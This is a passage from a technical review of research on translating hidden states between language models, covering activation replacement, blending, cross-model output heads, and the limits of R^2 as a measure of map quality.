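Zhang and Xin (2026) report the clearest failure in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They fitted a linear map to predict Pythia-410M's hidden states, scaled to length 1, from Pythia-160M's, using states from two thirds of the way through each model. The map reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 and an average cosine similarity of 0.97. They then tested it on 396 questions that require several steps of reasoning. Both models were given the same prompt, and the larger model answered with translated states in place of its own.

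| What the larger model's later layers received | Replies containing the right answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Its own state | 8.8 |
| Its own state, taken out and put back | 8.8 |
| Its own state plus a very small translated vector | 9.3 |
| A blend with a weight of 0.3 on the translated state | 4.9 |
| The translated state, rescaled to the normal length | 0.8 |
| The translated state, not rescaled | 0.3 |
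| The translated state of a different question | 0.5 |
| A random vector of the normal length | 0.0 |

Putting the model's own state back changed nothing, so the replacement procedure itself did no damage. The translated states were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length barely helped. A cosine similarity of 0.97 still leaves a large error. For two vectors of length 1, the distance between them is

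$$\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.9735} \approx 0.23$$

so the translated state misses the true one by nearly a quarter of its length.

The model was weak to begin with, answering only 35 questions (8.8 percent) correctly. The smaller model could also add little information about a prompt that both models had already processed, so the lack of improvement means little. The fall to 3 correct answers is more informative, because the model did about as badly with the right question's translated state as with another question's. Chen and colleagues' Pythia hybrid did better, but it was tested on average prediction loss, which is an easier test than answering a question in several steps, and their map also learned the lengths of the states.

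Replacement can work when no translation is necessary. In *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, Ramesh and Li (2025) gave two copies of a model different prompts. For example, one copy might be told that a person was at a landmark, while the other had to name the country the person was in. They then replaced the second copy's last-token state with the first copy's, and the second copy answered almost as well as a single model given both prompts. The second copy kept its own states for all its other tokens, so this is a much smaller change than replacing the whole sequence. For models with different coordinates, Ramesh and Li propose a linear map fitted once on general text.

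Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, replaced a single hidden state in one model with a state translated from a model of a different family. He trained small nonlinear networks to translate middle-layer states, and checked whether each question's translated state was closer to the target model's own state for that question than to its states for 19 other questions. It was for 45 to 50 percent of questions in three model pairs drawn from Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, where chance is 5 percent. From Qwen2 to FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions, the figure was exactly 5 percent.

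For the three successful pairs, he then gave the target only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced its last token's state with the translated state of a question. He let the model write 25 tokens and tested whether the result resembled that question more than the 19 others. It did in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and in none of the 30 control trials, which used another question's state. Both transfers into Mistral failed in all 30 trials, although their maps fitted just as well. Even the successful trials usually produced related text instead of an answer. For example, a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led to text about how many legs animals have.

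The positive result is fragile because the 30 trials are 10 questions run three times each, but the significance test, which gave a corrected p-value of 0.047, treats them as independent. The failures with Mistral are also hard to interpret, because the map, the choice of layer or Mistral's lack of instruction training could each have caused them.

### Blending a larger model's states into a smaller one

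Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, tried to correct a small model's mistakes with a larger model's states. They paired each of five source models (7 to 70 billion parameters) with each of four targets (1 to 3.8 billion), for 20 pairs. The anchor texts were the test questions, either 817 from TruthfulQA or 1,319 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. They took the last token's state at four depths in each model, scaled it to length 1 and fitted ridge maps with an offset on 70 percent of the questions. On the rest, the average $R^2$ was about 0.50 for TruthfulQA and 0.40 for GSM8K. With the best choice of layers, every pair had an $R^2$ of 0.62 to 0.68 on TruthfulQA.

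They then selected the questions that the source answered correctly and the target did not. For these, they blended the translated state $\hat h_B$ into the target's own state:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h_B + \alpha\,\lVert h_B \rVert\,\hat h_B$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the translated state completely replaces the target's own. The target then answered 14 to 50 percent of these questions correctly on TruthfulQA and 8.5 to 43 percent on GSM8K, with an average of about 25 percent on both.

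Complete replacement was rarely the best setting. The median best $\alpha$ was 0.5 on TruthfulQA, and on GSM8K the target corrected nothing when $\alpha$ was 0.8 or higher. The maps may have contributed little to this failure. Armstrong and colleagues computed one translated vector per question and apparently blended it into every token that the target wrote. At $\alpha = 1$, the states of all tokens in the reply would then point in the same direction at that layer, so the model would struggle to keep track of a calculation even if the map were perfect.

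The corrections at lower strengths are also weak evidence of transfer. Because the target had answered all of these questions incorrectly, any small disturbance might correct some of the answers. Armstrong and colleagues didn't inject random vectors or the translated states of other questions, and they don't report how many correct answers became wrong. They also give each pair's best result from 128 combinations of layers and strengths. If a random disturbance corrected 10 percent of answers on average, and a pair had 50 questions to correct, the best of 128 independent settings would correct about 21 percent by luck.

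### Speaking through another model's output head

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, replaced the target model's state after the last layer with a translation of the source model's final state. They used only the target's output head, the matrix that turns this state into a score for every token. A token is chosen from these scores and added to the text, the source model processes the extended text, and the cycle repeats.

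They tested 34 pairs of chat models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They fitted affine maps with a very small ridge penalty on 4,000 examples from either MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) or Alpaca (instructions). Where the tokenizers differed, they paired each token with the other model's token that ended at the same character or, if there was none, the next one to end after it. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, MMLU supplied about 1.55 million token pairs.

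The paper gives no held-out $R^2$ for these maps. It reports a residual of about $10^{-12}$ at every layer, which probably measures how precisely the software solved the regression equations. The residual can't be the map's error, because a matrix with about 15 million entries can't reproduce 1.55 million states with thousands of coordinates each that closely unless the models are exactly linearly related. For another pair, Olmo-3-7B and Llama-3-8B, the loss on test texts leveled off at about 0.86 after roughly 1,000 examples.

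The table shows accuracy on 100 MMLU questions.

| Source and target | Source alone (%) | Target alone (%) | Source with the target's head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3-8B | 70 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-8B to Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 70 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.2-1B | 58 | 42 | 58 |
| Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-8B | 42 | 58 | 36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-7B | 42 | 70 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-3-270M | 70 | 22 | 68 |

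Gorbett and Jana describe this as good transfer from strong models to weak ones and poor transfer in the other direction. Much of this pattern follows from the design, because the source model does nearly all the computation and a better output head can't add knowledge that the source lacks. The proper comparison is with the source model's own score, and by that standard Qwen loses almost nothing, even through the head of a model that performs no better than guessing, while Llama-3.2-1B loses 6 to 14 points. Each score comes from 100 questions, so its standard error is up to 5 points. In a separate experiment with nearly the same set-up, Llama-3-8B scored 58 instead of 48 through Qwen's head.

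Writing a whole reply is harder than answering a multiple-choice question, which requires only the scores of four letters to be right. On 100 Alpaca prompts, two language models rated the replies from 1 to 10. The 11 best pairs averaged 3.9 to 4.7, compared with 6.5 to 7.1 for large models using their own heads. Some of the pairs' replies were coherent, while others got stuck repeating a phrase. Gorbett and Jana say the pairs retain 60 to 70 percent of native quality, but the scale starts at 1. Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3-8B's head scored 4.47 and Llama alone scored 7.05, so the hybrid reached 57 percent of Llama's score when both are measured from 1.

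Ratings were higher when the two models had similar tokenizers. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of tokens that matched when both tokenizers split the same text. A final state mainly predicts the next token, so it is of little use to a head whose tokenizer splits the text differently. However, the ratings also depended on which model supplied the state and which supplied the head, which does not affect the token match. Mistral-Nemo scored 4.13 with Qwen2.5-14B's head, but Qwen2.5-14B scored only 1.86 with Mistral-Nemo's. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 4.00 with its own head and 1.18 with Llama-3-8B's, although 92.5 percent of the tokens match. The small model's final state contained enough information to produce better text, but the map did not convert it into a form that Llama's head could use.

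Gorbett and Jana also fitted maps between earlier layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was 0 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and rose only in the last one or two layers. They conclude that the models are compatible only near their outputs. But they appear to have sent the translated middle states to the output head, skipping the layers in between. A model's own middle states often give poor predictions when decoded this way too. Testing the target model's own states at the same layers would show whether the map caused the low accuracy.

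A forum post, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, reports a similar test with a classifier trained to predict the next token. From Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier was right 58.9 percent of the time with translated states and 63.4 percent with native ones. From Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was right 4.9 percent of the time with translated states. The post gives 10.3 percent as the best possible result for this pair, based on how often the two models' predictions agree. That ceiling seems too low, because the native classifiers were right 66.8 and 75.3 percent of the time and would agree at least 42 percent of the time if they were predicting the same words. The paired states probably often came before different words, in which case the low score is weak evidence about how well the map works.

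### From one subject to another

Armstrong and colleagues fitted maps on 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on GSM8K, and also did the reverse. The average $R^2$ fell from 0.34 to −3.83 for the maps fitted on TruthfulQA and from 0.26 to −1.73 for those fitted on GSM8K. They infer that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces in the models, and that a map has to be fitted on the subject it will be used for.

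The scores don't support so much. Perpendicular predictions of the right size would score −1, and a map that predicted the exact opposite of every state's deviation from the average would score −3. An $R^2$ of −3.83 therefore requires predictions that are also too large or wrong on average. Errors in the average are a likely cause. All the prompts end in the same word, "Answer:", so the last token's states within one dataset may be very similar. If a map got every difference between arithmetic problems right but its average prediction was off by 2.2 times the typical deviation, its $R^2$ would be

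$$1 - 2.2^2 \approx -3.8$$

An error in the offset would not affect a steering vector, but it would affect a replaced hidden state. Refitting only the offset on GSM8K would show how much of the failure this error explains. The 200 questions used for fitting also could not determine the maps in most directions, because the source states have at least 3,584 coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker's maps, fitted on 12,800 neutral texts, did worse on concept texts too, but their $R^2$ stayed above zero.

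The same caution applies to Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a Procrustes map had an $R^2$ of −0.56 on TruthfulQA and −1.29 on GSM8K. Their map had no offset or scaling. When states are clustered around a common average, a small error in their position is enough to make $R^2$ negative, even if the rotation preserves most of the differences between them.

Armstrong and colleagues never used a map from one subject to change answers in another. Gorbett and Jana measured task accuracy with text-embedding models. They trained a classifier on the target model's embeddings, then gave it embeddings translated from the source model. The table shows averages over three pairs of models from OpenAI, Google, Qwen and Mistral. It leaves out a fourth dataset, for which the paper gives conflicting native accuracies.

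| Texts used to fit the map | TREC, question types (%) | DBpedia, encyclopedia topics (%) | AG News, news topics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own training texts | 95 | 99 | 92 |
| Wikipedia and film reviews | 61 | 67 | 79 |
| The same, plus 128 texts from the dataset | 84 | 95 | 89 |
| No map, target's own embeddings | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Guessing would score at most 25 percent on any of these datasets, so maps fitted on other text carry over. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the relation between two models is largely independent of the task, but the losses of 13 to 35 points suggest that such a map leaves out much of what the classifier needs. Adding 128 texts from the dataset to the fitting data recovered most of the loss, and these texts need no labels.

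*Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* found smaller losses between the two Llama models. Maps fitted on general text did as well as maps fitted on the task itself for recognizing sports news, but were 3 points worse for toxicity and 14 points worse for sentiment. Results between Gemma and Qwen were erratic, and maps fitted on general text were sometimes better.

### What a good fit can miss

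Across Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, $R^2$ correlated at only −0.07 with the share of answers corrected. They take this to mean that getting the direction right matters more than explaining variance. A simpler explanation is that they fitted the map to predict the target's own state, including on questions that the target gets wrong. If the prediction were perfect, $\lVert h_B \rVert \hat h_B$ would equal $h_B$, so blending would change nothing at the end of the prompt for any value of $\alpha$, and the target would begin the same wrong answer. Any correction at that point has to come from differences between the translated state and the target's own, and these differences are smaller when $R^2$ is higher. Some of them may be useful, if the map has learned from other questions how the target represents correct answers, but $R^2$ doesn't measure which ones are.

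A map that fits poorly can also be good enough to replace part of a model's state. An individual's model card, *Linear operators between language model families*, describes linear maps from Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-2 with an $R^2$ of only 0.44 to 0.56. But when a linear prediction from Qwen's states replaced the output of one GPT-2 attention head, it recovered 98 percent of that head's effect, compared with 9 percent for a control with random weights. The rest of GPT-2's state was not replaced, so the prediction only had to capture this head's contribution.

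Researchers still usually fit maps to minimize average squared error, as Sudakov and colleagues do for all the target's layers at once. An example shows what this can miss. Suppose both models store the same two independent numbers, $x_1$ for the topic of a text and $x_2$ for whether a claim in it is true. Both numbers have mean zero, but $x_1$ has variance 100 and $x_2$ has variance 1. The target outputs "yes" if $x_2$ is positive and "no" if it is negative, and each is the correct answer for half of the texts.

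If the anchor texts make no claims, $x_2$ is zero in all of them. The smallest matrix that fits is then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

On more texts of this kind, the map is perfect. On texts that do make claims, it loses $x_2$, which accounts for only 1/101 of the variance, so its $R^2$ is still $1 - 1/101 = 0.99$. But it sends both $(12, 0.9)$, where the claim is true, and $(12, -0.9)$, where it is false, to $(12, 0)$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.997 with either actual state. Because the target model receives the same state in both cases, it gives the same answer and is right half the time.

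| Predicted state | $R^2$ | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| $(x_1,\ 0)$ | 0.99 | 50 |
| $(0.8\,x_1,\ x_2)$ | 0.96 | 100 |
| $(0,\ x_2)$ | 0.01 | 100 |

Only the map with the highest $R^2$ fails. A steering test could also miss the problem, because this map leaves a vector that changes the topic, such as $(5, 0)$, unchanged. Calculating $R^2$ for $x_2$ alone would reveal it, since the result is 0 for the first map and 1 for the other two. In a real model, the later layers' output depends on many directions at once, and nonlinearly, so the most direct check is to run those layers on the translated state and compare the outputs.
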